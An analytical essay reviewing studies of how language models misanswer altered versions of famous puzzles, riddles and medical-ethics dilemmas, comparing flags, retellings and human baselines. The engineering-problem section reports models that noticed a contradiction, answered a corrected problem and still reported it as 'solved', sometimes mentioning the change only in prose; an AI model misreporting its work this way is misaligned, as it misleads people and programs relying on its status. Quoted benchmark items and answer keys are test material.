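The cause of the error matters to theorists, because it determines what the error reveals about a model's moral reasoning, and to anyone trying to fix the problem. But a doctor treating a child who needs blood needs advice that fits the child's actual family. Whether the model recalled the textbook case or silently "corrected" the doctor's wording, its advice is about parents who refuse. The doctor can't tell which happened and can't safely follow the advice in either case.

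The danger is probably small in the transfusion case, because a doctor who has just spoken to the parents will notice that the reply is about somebody else. The risk is greater when the reader doesn't know the decisive fact or has overlooked it. This might happen to a student learning from the reply, or to a doctor with a long case history in which one line about consent settles the question. The researchers recommend that doctors use these systems to complement clinical expertise, with human oversight.

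Good results on ordinary questions make that oversight harder to maintain. In BMJ's *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025), the ethicist Daniel Sokol describes giving o3 a test he uses with medical students and clinicians. The model scored 43 out of 44, better than the vast majority of people who had taken the test, but its answer to Mollick was that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

The two results are compatible if most of the test cases are what they appear to be. We can treat Sokol's result as a 98% chance of good advice on a typical case. Suppose also, using invented figures, that one case in ten only resembles a typical one and that the model gets half of those wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, it would give bad advice on about 20 of the 900 typical ones and 50 of the 100 lookalikes. A test made up only of typical cases would miss most of the bad advice.

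Sokol has since written a second test, on professional boundaries, which he describes in BMJ's *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026). Its 11 scenarios come from real situations, four professors of medical ethics determined the answers, and he keeps the content secret. Secrecy keeps a model from memorizing the scenarios, but not from mistaking an unusual case for a common one. To measure that risk, a test would need cases that look typical but differ in one decisive fact.

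## Telling the model that the wording is deliberate

Soffer and colleagues couldn't rule out that their models had read the parents' consent as a mistake in the prompt. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation directly in *Recitation over Reasoning*, though with arithmetic and logic puzzles rather than dilemmas. They gave models altered items with and without a note that the wording was deliberate. If the models had been treating the alterations as typos, the note should have removed most of the errors.

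### One changed phrase

The RoR-Bench benchmark contains 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, half of them mathematical and half about reasoning. Seventeen annotators collected easy puzzles from the internet, mostly brain teasers and reasoning exercises for children, and altered each one. The altered version had to require a different idea rather than just different numbers, have only one reasonable answer, and stay as close as possible to the original wording. At least one moderator then checked each pair.

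In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered item, they drive away from each other and never meet.

In another example, a boat that does 15 km/h in still water travels downstream for eight hours on a 3 km/h current, and the question is how long the return trip takes. If the boat sails downstream, it covers (15 + 3) × 8 = 144 km and needs 144 / (15 − 3) = 12 hours to get back. In the altered item the boat *drifts* downstream, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and can return in two hours. OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours to both versions.

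A change to a puzzle is most plausibly a mistake when it affects only a word or two, so these puzzles are a reasonable place to look for charitable misreading.

Yan and colleagues tested 23 models, two of them both with and without long reasoning, and gave each five attempts at every problem. GPT-4o marked the replies right or wrong against an answer key. It too had to be told firmly that the problems contained no typos and that the key was correct, because otherwise it questioned the problem instead of the reply.

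That detail is some of the best evidence in the paper for charitable misreading, since GPT-4o apparently detected a mismatch and attributed it to an error in the text. But GPT-4o had been given the correct answer, which made the mismatch hard to overlook. A model solving the puzzle unaided doesn't have that answer to alert it.

### The flag and its effect

The team put a flag they call the "Forced Correct" prompt before the problem. In it, they told the model that the problems "are guaranteed to be correct" and that it should "strictly follow the literal meaning of the problem".

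Without the flag, models scored about 73 out of 100 on the familiar originals and 21 on the altered items, an average drop of 51.96 points. Flagging the altered items reduced the average drop to 46.90 points, a reduction of about a tenth, and no model's drop shrank by more than about a fifth. The table gives some of the individual scores, with the last column calculated from the unflagged original.

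| Model | Original | Original with flag | Altered | Altered with flag | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.08 | 86.21 | 29.87 | 41.01 | 20% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.89 | 78.99 | 26.59 | 37.22 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.90 | 44.43 | 20.89 | 31.89 | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without long reasoning | 77.34 | 72.41 | 26.83 | 35.44 | 17% |
| o3-mini | 85.95 | 87.09 | 24.94 | 31.01 | 10% |
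| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.46 | 86.08 | 22.66 | 26.33 | 6% |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86.08 | 86.58 | 19.36 | 17.34 | None (the score fell) |

Long reasoning doesn't explain why the flag helped some models more than others. Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reason at length before they answer, yet o1 gained three times as much as DeepSeek-R1. Even with the flag, o1 got 43% of the altered items wrong on all five tries.

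RoR-Bench also has 57 pairs of questions about images, many of them famous optical illusions. With the flag, the average drop on these pairs shrank from 35.21 points to 31.50, again by about a tenth. GPT-4.5 was an exception, and its score on the altered image questions rose from 17.89 to 40.70.

### How much charity could remain

Some of the flag's small effect may come from more careful reading and not from fewer assumed slips. Let *c* be the share of the gap that comes from charitable misreading, *f* the fraction of those errors that the flag removes, and *g* the fraction of all the other errors that it removes. Then

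$$\text{share of gap closed} = c f + (1 - c)\,g \approx 0.10$$

If the flag always works on a charitable reader, *f* is 1 and *c* can be at most a tenth. For charitable misreading to account for half of the gap, *f* could be at most a fifth, so models would have to keep assuming a slip in at least four cases out of five after the user had ruled it out.

There is at least one example of a model dismissing such a flag. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and included the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem". A reasoning model took the sentence for a typo and solved the usual puzzle. One example isn't enough to estimate how often models dismiss flags, but it means we can't assume that *f* is 1.

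Still, this does little to defend the models. Once a user has asked for a literal reading, ignoring the request doesn't serve any purpose the user could have. If a model answers the familiar dilemma anyway, its error is much closer to a failure of recall than to a charitable misreading.

A better defence is that the flag was weak. It was a general assurance, like those at the top of an exam paper, and it didn't mention that the puzzle differed from a well-known one. A model could treat the problem as correct, try to follow it literally, and still read "drifts" as "sails". That would explain why the flag had so little effect. But the model would then have overlooked the alteration, and charitable misreading requires it to have noticed.

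For these puzzles and models, I think the result is strong evidence against the typo explanation as the main cause. It is much weaker evidence about moral shallowness, because whether two cars will meet is not a moral question. The models also all date from early 2025 or before.

### Showing the original, or other altered items

Yan and colleagues also considered whether the models answered wrongly because they had not been prepared for trick questions. To test this, they added worked examples to the prompt and reported the results for nine leading models.

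In one condition, the prompt began with the familiar original and its solution. A user who has just shown the model that solution is unlikely to be asking for it again, so the model should be less inclined to assume the altered wording is a mistake, even without a flag. Scores on the altered items rose by 5.16 points on average, and by 12.52 when the team also added the flag. o1 reached 49.37, its best result on the altered items, while DeepSeek-R1 reached only 28.99.

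This condition may understate what models can do, since it also puts the stock answer in the prompt, where they can copy it. Another condition avoided this by using *other* altered items as the examples. One example raised scores by 3.82 points, and five raised them by 10.33. Five altered examples should alert any reader to look for a change in the next item, yet the nine models still got most of the altered items wrong.

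Some of those "wrong" answers are worth re-examining, however. In one original puzzle, four people must cross a river within 17 minutes using a single swimming ring. They need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross, and at most two can use the ring together. In the solution, people carry the ring back for the others. In the altered version, only people who can't swim need the ring, and the fastest three can swim. According to the answer key, everyone crosses at once, which takes 10 minutes.

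When o1 received an English translation of this item, with the original as an example, it had someone carry the ring back as before. That schedule still gets everyone across in 17 minutes, which is all the question asks for, though Yan and colleagues describe it as another failure. The answer is clumsy and suggests that o1 was reciting, but it isn't false. Jang and colleagues addressed the same problem in their own puzzles by adding instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution". If the old answer still works for many altered items in RoR-Bench, the gap in accuracy between original and altered items is smaller than it looks.

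### Problems with no solution

Of the 158 altered text items, 32 have no solution. One, for instance, asks the solver to find the odd ball using an inaccurate balance. The nine leading models did very badly on these items, and none scored above 15 without help.

With the flag, the nine models gained 10.76 points on the unsolvable items, compared with about 8 points on the altered items as a whole. One might have expected the flag to lower scores on the unsolvable items, because someone who hears that a problem is "guaranteed to be correct" could reasonably infer that it has an answer.

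| Model | No help | Flag | One unsolvable example | Flag and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 13.13 | 30.63 | 25.63 | 58.13 |
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 16.25 | 11.25 | 46.88 |
| o1 | 13.75 | 26.88 | 30.00 | 41.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.13 | 8.75 | 9.38 | 11.25 |

For GPT-4.5, the flag alone added 17.5 points and the example alone 12.5, but the two together added 45. It looks as if the model could recognise impossible problems but treated them as solvable by default. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the view that models fail because of what they assume about the question, since a cooperative listener normally assumes that a question has an answer.

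A less flattering interpretation is that the model may just reply "there is no solution" more often, because the example shows that this reply is acceptable. Ruling this out would require using the same prompt with solvable problems and counting how many the model wrongly calls unsolvable. DeepSeek-R1 also did not improve as GPT-4.5 did, and still failed on almost nine attempts in ten.

### The cost on unaltered problems

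A flag can also do harm when a puzzle is what it appears to be, as most puzzles that people type into a chatbot presumably are. On the familiar originals, the flag lowered the average score by 3.24 points. Much of that drop came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose score fell from 81.90 to 44.43.

Yan and colleagues examined the errors and found that models had become too strict about wording. In one original problem, a stranger in a library suggests that she and the reader each show one side of a coin. She pays 3 yuan if both show heads and 1 yuan if both show tails, and otherwise the reader pays her 2 yuan. The question is whether the game is fair. It isn't, because if she shows heads at random three times in eight, she wins an average of an eighth of a yuan per round whatever the reader does. With the flag in place, Gemini 2.0 Pro replied that the problem hadn't defined fairness and didn't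 ask whether the game was fair. The second claim is plainly untrue, so the instruction to read literally had not produced a literal reading.

Gemini's scores also show how easily one can misjudge a flag's effect by looking only at the gap between original and altered items. When both are flagged, the gap shrinks from 61 points to 12.5, but more than three-quarters of that change comes from Gemini doing worse on the originals.

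Whether a permanent flag is worth having depends on how many of the puzzles are altered. With the flag, Gemini 2.0 Pro gained 11 points on altered puzzles and lost 37.5 on originals, so its overall score would rise only if more than 77% of the puzzles were altered. For GPT-4.5 the threshold is about 15%, and o1, which lost nothing, would benefit at any share above zero. The flag suits a tester who expects every puzzle to have a twist, but a company writing standing instructions for a chatbot has to be more careful, because its users may also send original puzzles.

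### General and specific flags

The "Forced Correct" prompt is a *general* flag, because the same words could go in front of any problem. A *specific* flag would name the familiar problem it rules out ("this is not the standard surgeon riddle") or state the changed fact ("the parents have agreed to the transfusion").

The explanations predict different responses to a general flag and to a statement of the changed fact. A charitable reader who believes the flag should respond about equally to both, because each rules out a slip in the wording. A model that makes recall errors should benefit much more from being told the changed fact, because with a general flag it still has to find the change itself. A morally shallow model might repeat the changed fact and still give the stock verdict.

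No published experiment appears to have compared the two on the same items. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about general instructions. It used 149 altered items made from 25 well-known puzzles and tried to reduce errors with prohibitions such as "Do not use any external knowledge" and "Do not make assumptions about missing information". The prohibitions did not mention typos or changes to the puzzles, but five small open models still improved by 4.7 to 10.1 points, with an average of 6.6.

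That is slightly more than the average gain in RoR-Bench from the "Forced Correct" prompt, which did rule out typos. The models and puzzles differ, so the comparison is rough. But if an instruction that never mentions typos helps about as much, the "Forced Correct" prompt may have worked mainly by making models more careful.

There are only scattered cases of specific flags. The user who asked a chatbot whether it mattered that the riddle began with "a man and his cousin" in effect supplied one and got a correct answer. The Tower of Hanoi sentence was also specific, but it failed.

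In the boat puzzle, o1 missed the change when the prompt said the boat was "floating" downstream and when it said "drifting", but noticed it when the prompt used both words. Repeating the changed fact seems to have flagged that specific change. This result fits both explanations, because two words are harder to overlook than one and also less likely to be a slip.

The more clearly a flag states the changed fact, the closer it comes to giving away the answer. If a model gets the dead-people prompt right only after being told "remember, the five are already dead," it can use the fact, which counts against moral shallowness. But it might not have noticed the fact by itself.

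### Models from 2026

Newer models still make the error when nobody tells them the wording has been changed. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with long reasoning switched off. The models averaged 84.9% on well-known riddles and 50.7% on altered ones. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and gave no advice about strategy.

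The closest recent experiment with a warning uses engineering problems. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and one that a changed value or assumption makes physically impossible. They gave these to 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

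In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads should lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows this end has moved down by 2.84 mm. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the gauge reading aside, solved the remaining problem and reported it as solved.

This was typical. When given no warning, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In all 12 replies the model mentioned the flaw, and in 11 it answered a corrected version. AI raters labelled the replies. No human expert has checked the labels, but the numbers in the answers were mostly consistent with them.

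These models do what the charitable explanation describes. They notice something odd, treat it as a mistake and answer the question that makes sense. Unlike in the replies to the surgeon riddle, they also mention the correction. This still isn't entirely safe, because in five of the 11 replies the correction appeared only in the prose. A program that read just the structured answer would have found a solved problem and no sign that the model had changed it.

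For nine of the pairs, Yang and Wang also tried a prompt that began, "Before solving, check the problem statement. It may be flawed". It listed the kinds of flaw to look for, told the model not to solve a flawed problem, and replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" as a possible status. Across all 14 models, rejections of impossible problems rose from 82 to 118 out of 126. The prompt eliminated about four-fifths of the misses, whereas the flag in RoR-Bench closed a tenth of the gap.

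Several differences could account for this. The models are more than a year newer, and the prompt described what to look for. Recall errors were also probably rare, because there was no famous beam problem whose answer the models could repeat by mistake. Finally, several of the models had already noticed the flaws but lacked a suitable way to report them. When the researchers changed the status options and asked for the type of defect, without any instruction to check, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9.

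The warning also differs from a flag in that it presents the odd wording as possibly wrong, while a flag confirms that it's right. This matters for the typo defence because doing well with the warning shows that a model can find a contradiction, not that it would accept a surprising but coherent statement as written.

As with RoR-Bench, performance on valid problems got worse. With the warning, wrong rejections of valid problems rose from 5 to 16 out of 126. With the new status options alone, Opus 4.8 solved 19 valid problems, down from 24.

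A single comparison with and without a flag can also mislead, because results can vary widely under the same prompt. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs with the ordinary prompt, but only 12 with the same prompt a day or so later. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model had changed or varies that much between runs. Either way, the drop is larger than any effect of the flag on altered text items in RoR-Bench, so an experiment with flags needs repeated, interleaved runs of both conditions.

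### No flagged test of a moral dilemma

No published experiment appears to have measured how often models still give the stock verdict on an altered moral dilemma when told that the wording is deliberate, for example that the five people on the track really are dead or that the parents really have consented. The evidence on telling models this comes from puzzles, and applying it to moral cases assumes that models handle famous dilemmas in much the same way as famous brain teasers.

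*OMIT the Action* (2026) comes fairly close to telling the model that the wording is deliberate. It studies omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. In one condition, the model first gives a tentative yes or no to a dilemma. It then imagines the same situation with the default reversed, so that what would have happened without a decision now requires one, and vice versa. The prompt tells it to judge this version "on its own merits" and not to carry over its first conclusion. Finally, it answers the original dilemma again.

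That instruction targets the right fault, since a model making a recall error carries over a conclusion. But the model creates the reversed version itself, so it can't overlook the change or mistake it for a user's slip. The final question is also about the dilemma as first posed, not the altered one.

A second study suggests that a moral flag would need careful wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) compares prompts that begin "You know the Trolley Problem" with prompts that describe the trolley, the lever and the people on the tracks, because naming the problem may trigger a trained default instead of a judgment about the case. Neither kind of prompt contains an alteration. But if the name alone can trigger the default, a flag such as "this is not the usual trolley problem" might produce the answer it is meant to prevent. A flag that states the changed fact without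 naming the problem would avoid that risk.

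## The same easy problem in an unfamiliar setting

A flag leaves the well-known wording in the prompt, where it can still trigger the stock answer. Retelling the altered item in a new setting removes that wording, and a model that then answers correctly must be able to handle the logic. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made this comparison with mathematical and logical puzzles. They collected 97 puzzles that are common on the internet and made a small edit to each so that the answer became obvious, creating what they called "unpuzzles". They also retold 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings, as "context-shifted" items.

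### Chameleons and football fans

In one of the originals, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

They can't, though it takes some thought to see why. When a purple chameleon meets a yellow one, purple and yellow each lose one member and maroon gains two. The difference between purple and yellow stays the same, while maroon's count rises by three relative to each of them. Other meetings work the same way, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. If every chameleon ended up the same colour, the other two colours would both have zero members, so the difference between them would be zero. Those two colours would therefore have to start with a difference divisible by three, but the starting differences are 2,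 2 and 4.

The altered item has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Purple and yellow are now equal in number, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one. After 15 meetings, all 30 have turned maroon like the other 17, so the answer is an easy yes.

In the context-shifted item there are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both decide they were wrong and switch to the third. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off, and then everyone supports Chelsea. The same shortcut solves the chameleon problem, although the chameleons can only all turn maroon, while any of the three clubs could end up with all the fans because 49 − 31 is 18, which is divisible by three.

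Gemini 1.5 Pro answered no to the altered chameleon puzzle. It copied the new numbers correctly, then tried to prove impossibility using remainders, and reached that conclusion only by getting a remainder wrong. o1 answered yes, but it also relied on remainders. It showed that they don't rule out an all-maroon island and concluded that one must be possible, which doesn't follow. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up.

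### Scores on the three versions

Across ten models, the average score fell from 80% on the 97 originals to 44% on the altered items. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell the most, from 79.4% to 17.5%, and o3's fell the least, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

Four people also checked replies from eight of the models for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. Their counts work out to 82% of wrong answers containing such material, from 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 45% of wrong answers, the model reproduced nearly the whole original solution. For the reasoning models o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that figure was 56%. About 18% of correct answers also contained borrowed steps, including o1's reply about the chameleons.

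The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 64 puzzles that exist in all three versions.

| Model | Original | Altered | Context-shifted | Gain from retelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
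| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 6 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 5 |

All nine models did better on the retold items, by 10.7 points on average. Some of the individual gains are tiny, such as o3's five points, which amount to three puzzles out of 64. The improvement across all nine models is more convincing, but it is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. All the models answered the same retold items, so a few unusually easy ones would have helped them all.

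These models all date from 2025 or earlier. A newer model, Claude Fable, scored 81.9% on SimpleBench, a set of over 200 questions, including trick questions. That is close to the 83.7% average of nine people. The gap between altered and retold items may well be smaller in current models. It would also be harder to interpret, because the retold items are now public too.

### Did the filter create the gain?

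Malek and colleagues chose puzzles whose answer was a number or a category, and asked o1 and a Gemini Flash model to retell them, changing the language and setting but keeping the logic and the answer. They checked that the answer was still the same, then gave each new item to the model that had written it. If the model answered wrongly, they discarded the item and started again. Finally, they checked the logic by hand and edited the text, though three-quarters of the items needed little or no editing.

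Discarding items the model got wrong is a problem because it selects for retellings that models find easy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves half of all possible retellings 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Without the filter, it would average 60%. If it tries 50 retellings of each kind once, it will solve about 40 of the easier ones and 20 of the harder ones. On a second attempt at those 60, it would average 67%. The filter alone would have added seven points, a large part of a gain of 10.7.

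The altered items were selected in the opposite way. Their writers were instructed to check that large models still gave the original solution or answer, and to try another edit if the models didn't. So the study compares items selected because models failed on them with items selected because a model succeeded, and both choices widen the gap.

This bias probably doesn't explain all of the gains. o1 should have benefited more than most, since it helped filter the items, yet it gained only nine points and got 41% of the retold items wrong. The seven models that had no part in the filtering gained 10 points on average. The filter may still have raised their scores, because a retelling that is easy for o1 is probably easy for other models too. I would trust the direction of the effect more than its size, and I wouldn't rely on the smallest gains.

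A better design would have people write the retellings and keep them all, whatever the models answered. It would also retell the *originals*. *BAMO at SemEval-2024 Task 9* (2024) describes an earlier benchmark, BRAINTEASER, that did this with brain teasers, keeping the misleading assumption but moving the question to another situation. With all four versions, one could calculate how much more retelling helps when the puzzle has been altered:

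$$\text{extra gain} = (\text{retold altered} - \text{altered}) - (\text{retold original} - \text{original})$$

In the Unpuzzles data, the first bracket is 10.7 points, and the second, the effect of retelling on the original puzzles, is unknown. If retelling also raised scores on the originals, perhaps because a language model writes puzzles more clearly than they are written online, then part of the 10.7 points would not be due to familiarity. If retelling lowered those scores because the models could no longer recall the solution, the case for memory would be stronger than it looks now.

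### What the gain can't decide

If the models had been unable to solve the easy problems, a new setting shouldn't have helped. Allowing for the filter, inability alone can't explain the failures, a conclusion we can draw only because of the context-shifted control. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found a similar weakness with their altered puzzles, of which o3 solved 59.7% and GPT-4o 29.5%. But they had no retold versions, so we can't tell from their scores how many of the puzzles each model failed were ones it was able to solve.

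Malek and colleagues attribute the gain to memorization of the original puzzles, but charitable misreading would also predict it. Someone who sees "15 purple" may suspect a typing error for "13 purple", whereas "31 Spurs fans" doesn't closely resemble any famous question. The scores are therefore evidence that the models can solve the problem, but they don't show whether the earlier errors came from recall or charitable misreading. The borrowed steps don't show this either, since charitable misreading would also lead a model to give the original's solution.

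Some of the published replies are more informative because they show the model using the altered numbers. Gemini 1.5 Pro calculated with 15 purple chameleons, and if it had taken 15 for a mistake it would have used 13. In another item, four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg, and the edit raises the boat's limit from 100 kg to 300 kg, so one trip is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, noted that the total was within the limit, and then wrote that they couldn't all cross at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg". Its plan took five crossings, one of them with 170 kg on board, which is over the original limit. Claude had therefore accepted the new limit but still followed the routine for the old question.

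One reply looks more like a reinterpretation of the text. An old riddle asks how many ducks there are if two are ahead of another, two are behind another, and one is in the middle. The answer is three, in single file. In the altered item, the ducks stand around a chicken, two in front, two behind and one to the left, which makes five. o1 answered three and explained that "Chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks. Its explanation plainly accounts for the new word while keeping the old answer. But a nickname would be a strange explanation if o1 had treated the new word as the user's typing error.

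Malek and colleagues picked these replies partly because they were funny, so the replies can't show how often models answer this way. But together with the small effect of flags on RoR-Bench, they make recall the more likely explanation for puzzles of this kind.

The other puzzling result is that retelling the altered items in a new setting removed only about a fifth of the errors, lowering the models' failure rate from 48% to 38%. Four-fifths of the errors on the full set of altered items contained steps from the original. If recall caused most of those errors, retelling should have removed more of them.

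The retold items may not be unfamiliar enough. A model that knows the chameleon puzzle well might recognise it when it is retold with football fans, and start calculating remainders again. This is a guess, because the team counted borrowed steps only in the replies to the altered items.

Some of the answers marked wrong may also be defensible. One altered item asks how many socks a man must take from a dark drawer of blue, black and red socks "to have one sock for each foot". The keyed answer is two. o1's answer was four, which guarantees a matching pair, and most people who want a sock for each foot want them to match. If the retellings kept ambiguities like this one, the errors would have carried over too.

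### A consent case outside medicine

The same control would be useful for moral questions, where it is difficult to tell whether a model is reasoning about the problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Haas and colleagues for evaluating moral competence, which calls this difficulty the *facsimile problem*.

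Take the transfusion case in which the parents have already agreed. A context-shifted version might read:

> A boy is stranded on a sandbank as the tide comes in, and a rescue crew can reach him only by motorboat. The grandparents who are raising him belong to a community that rejects engines. They have told the crew to use the boat. What should the crew do?

The crew should launch the boat, and nobody objects. A reply that urges them to go ahead despite the grandparents' objections includes a made-up refusal, as many models' replies did with the parents. The grader has to check for this mistake as well as the recommended act, because launching the boat would probably be right even if the grandparents had refused.

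For the same reason, the test needs a second version in which the grandparents do refuse. A model that answers "launch the boat" in both versions and never mentions the grandparents may simply favour rescues. But suppose it discusses the refusal when there is one, recommends launching without raising a refusal when there isn't, and still adds a refusal that isn't there in the hospital case. Moral shallowness would then be a poor explanation of the hospital error. Charitable misreading and recall error would both remain possible, as they do for the chameleons.

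A failure on the sandbank would be harder to interpret. The model might not respond to consent, or the story might still resemble the textbook case. Moral dilemmas are hard to disguise because a child in danger and a guardian with religious objections make a familiar pattern in any setting.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) offers a way to check for this. Its dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o-mini retold each post in more abstract terms, then judged three times whether the result seemed to come from that forum. Only the 7.2% of posts that it never recognised stayed in the dataset. An experimenter could likewise ask a model whether the retelling of an altered dilemma resembles a well-known case. This filter discards a lot of material, but it avoids the main flaw in the Unpuzzles procedure because it selects retellings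 by how familiar they seem, regardless of whether a model solves them.

Other recent studies use parts of this design. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which presents a framework for giving psychological tests to language models, includes the trolley problem both in its usual form and as an airplane crash. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) varies how the trolley can be diverted, in one case with a demolition charge that forces it onto a service track. Both change the setting or the mechanism but keep the conflict, so they retell the original dilemma rather than an altered item. The Llama model began several of its replies with "There is no one right answer", which is a fair response to those dilemmas but would be a mistake in the sandbank case, where the grandparents have agreed.

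## How people answer the same questions

The typo defence depends partly on the claim that a model that takes an altered riddle for the famous one is only doing what a sensible listener would do. Fascendini and colleagues gave well-known and altered riddles to nine models and 100 people. The models did much better on the well-known riddles, while the people did much better on the altered ones.

### Riddles with the trick removed

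In one of the 30 original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The question is "How is this possible?" and the answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is possible simply because Monday follows Sunday. The researchers also changed a few words in each of the other riddles to remove the puzzle.

The participants wrote their answers on paper on the Princeton campus, with no time limit, and received course credit or $10. Each answered three original and three altered questions in random order. The models answered all 60 questions ten times, one question at a time.

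People answered 50.5% of the original questions and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly, while the models got 84.9% and 50.7% right. People also changed their approach to suit the question, using a trick interpretation for 63.3% of the original questions but only 11.6% of the altered ones. The models used one for 82.7% and 49.7%, and 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered questions relied on a trick interpretation.

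The percentages below vary widely between models. The last column comes from a separate memory test, in which each model received the first 40% of each original riddle and had to continue it word for word.

| | Originals correct | Altered items correct | Originals recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
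| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | Not tested |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clear exception. On the altered items, it did better than the people and hardly ever used a trick interpretation, while the other eight models averaged 46%.

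The more of a riddle a model could recite, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. For altered versions, the odds ratio was 0.76 per standard deviation of recall, so a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly would drop to about 43% if its recall were one standard deviation higher.

Recall errors would produce this pattern, but so would charitable misreading, because a model can only read an altered riddle as the original if it has learned the original. The pattern is harder to explain if models treat anything that sounds like a riddle as a trick question, since that should affect obscure riddles about as much as famous ones.

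But knowing the original riddle doesn't make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same share of the riddles, yet Gemini scored 51 points higher on the altered items, so memorization doesn't explain the gap between them.

### Is it rational to expect a trick?

Most texts that look like riddles are riddles, so one could argue that a model has good statistical reasons to expect a trick and that its errors are rational guesses. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whether we call it pattern matching or rational inference, the models didn't check whether the content of the question called for a trick.

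This reply works well where the trick answer contradicts the text. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so the three-generation answer no longer fits, because three people with one fish each would leave one over. Even if 99 riddles in 100 have a trick, that justifies looking for one but not giving an answer that the text rules out.

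The main scoring method also gave credit for trick answers that fit the text, such as that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and he left on a Monday. So a model lost little by expecting a trick if it then checked its answer against the text. The answer key isn't perfect, though. One altered riddle describes a number that stays the same when you add it to itself and divide by two. The listed answer is "any number", so it's unclear whether a model would have got credit for zero, which solves both the original and the altered riddle.

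The objection is stronger when the question itself suggests a trick. Nine of the 30 altered items still end with a question about how the situation is possible, which implies that it seems impossible. Another ten end with "What am I?" or similar, which marks them as riddles but doesn't imply a contradiction. The other eleven, such as "What do you call a fly with wings?", have neither ending. If the endings caused the errors, the first group should have the most. Fascendini and colleagues don't report scores by group, but they have published their data, so somebody could check.

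People read the same endings and rarely looked for a trick in the altered items, so the endings alone don't make a mistake inevitable. The models may still have taken "Monday" for a slip and answered the riddle about Sunday. This explanation is most plausible when only one word has changed, according to the noisy-channel calculation for the surgeon riddle. The experiment can't rule it out, because nobody told the models that the wording was deliberate.

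### What the people didn't know

The human scores would count against charitable misreading only if the participants had known the originals, and most apparently didn't. They solved only half of the originals, or 36.7% when the scorers accepted just one answer to each. The researchers also excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. They excluded only eight of 600 trials for this reason, so either few people knew the riddles or few said so.

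Someone who has never heard the riddle about the cowboy and his horse won't assume the altered version is a misstatement of it or repeat a memorized answer. They will read it as an ordinary question. People's score of 80.5% therefore shows that the altered items are clear enough as written, but it doesn't show how someone who knew the riddle by heart would respond. Such people might well make the same mistake as the models.

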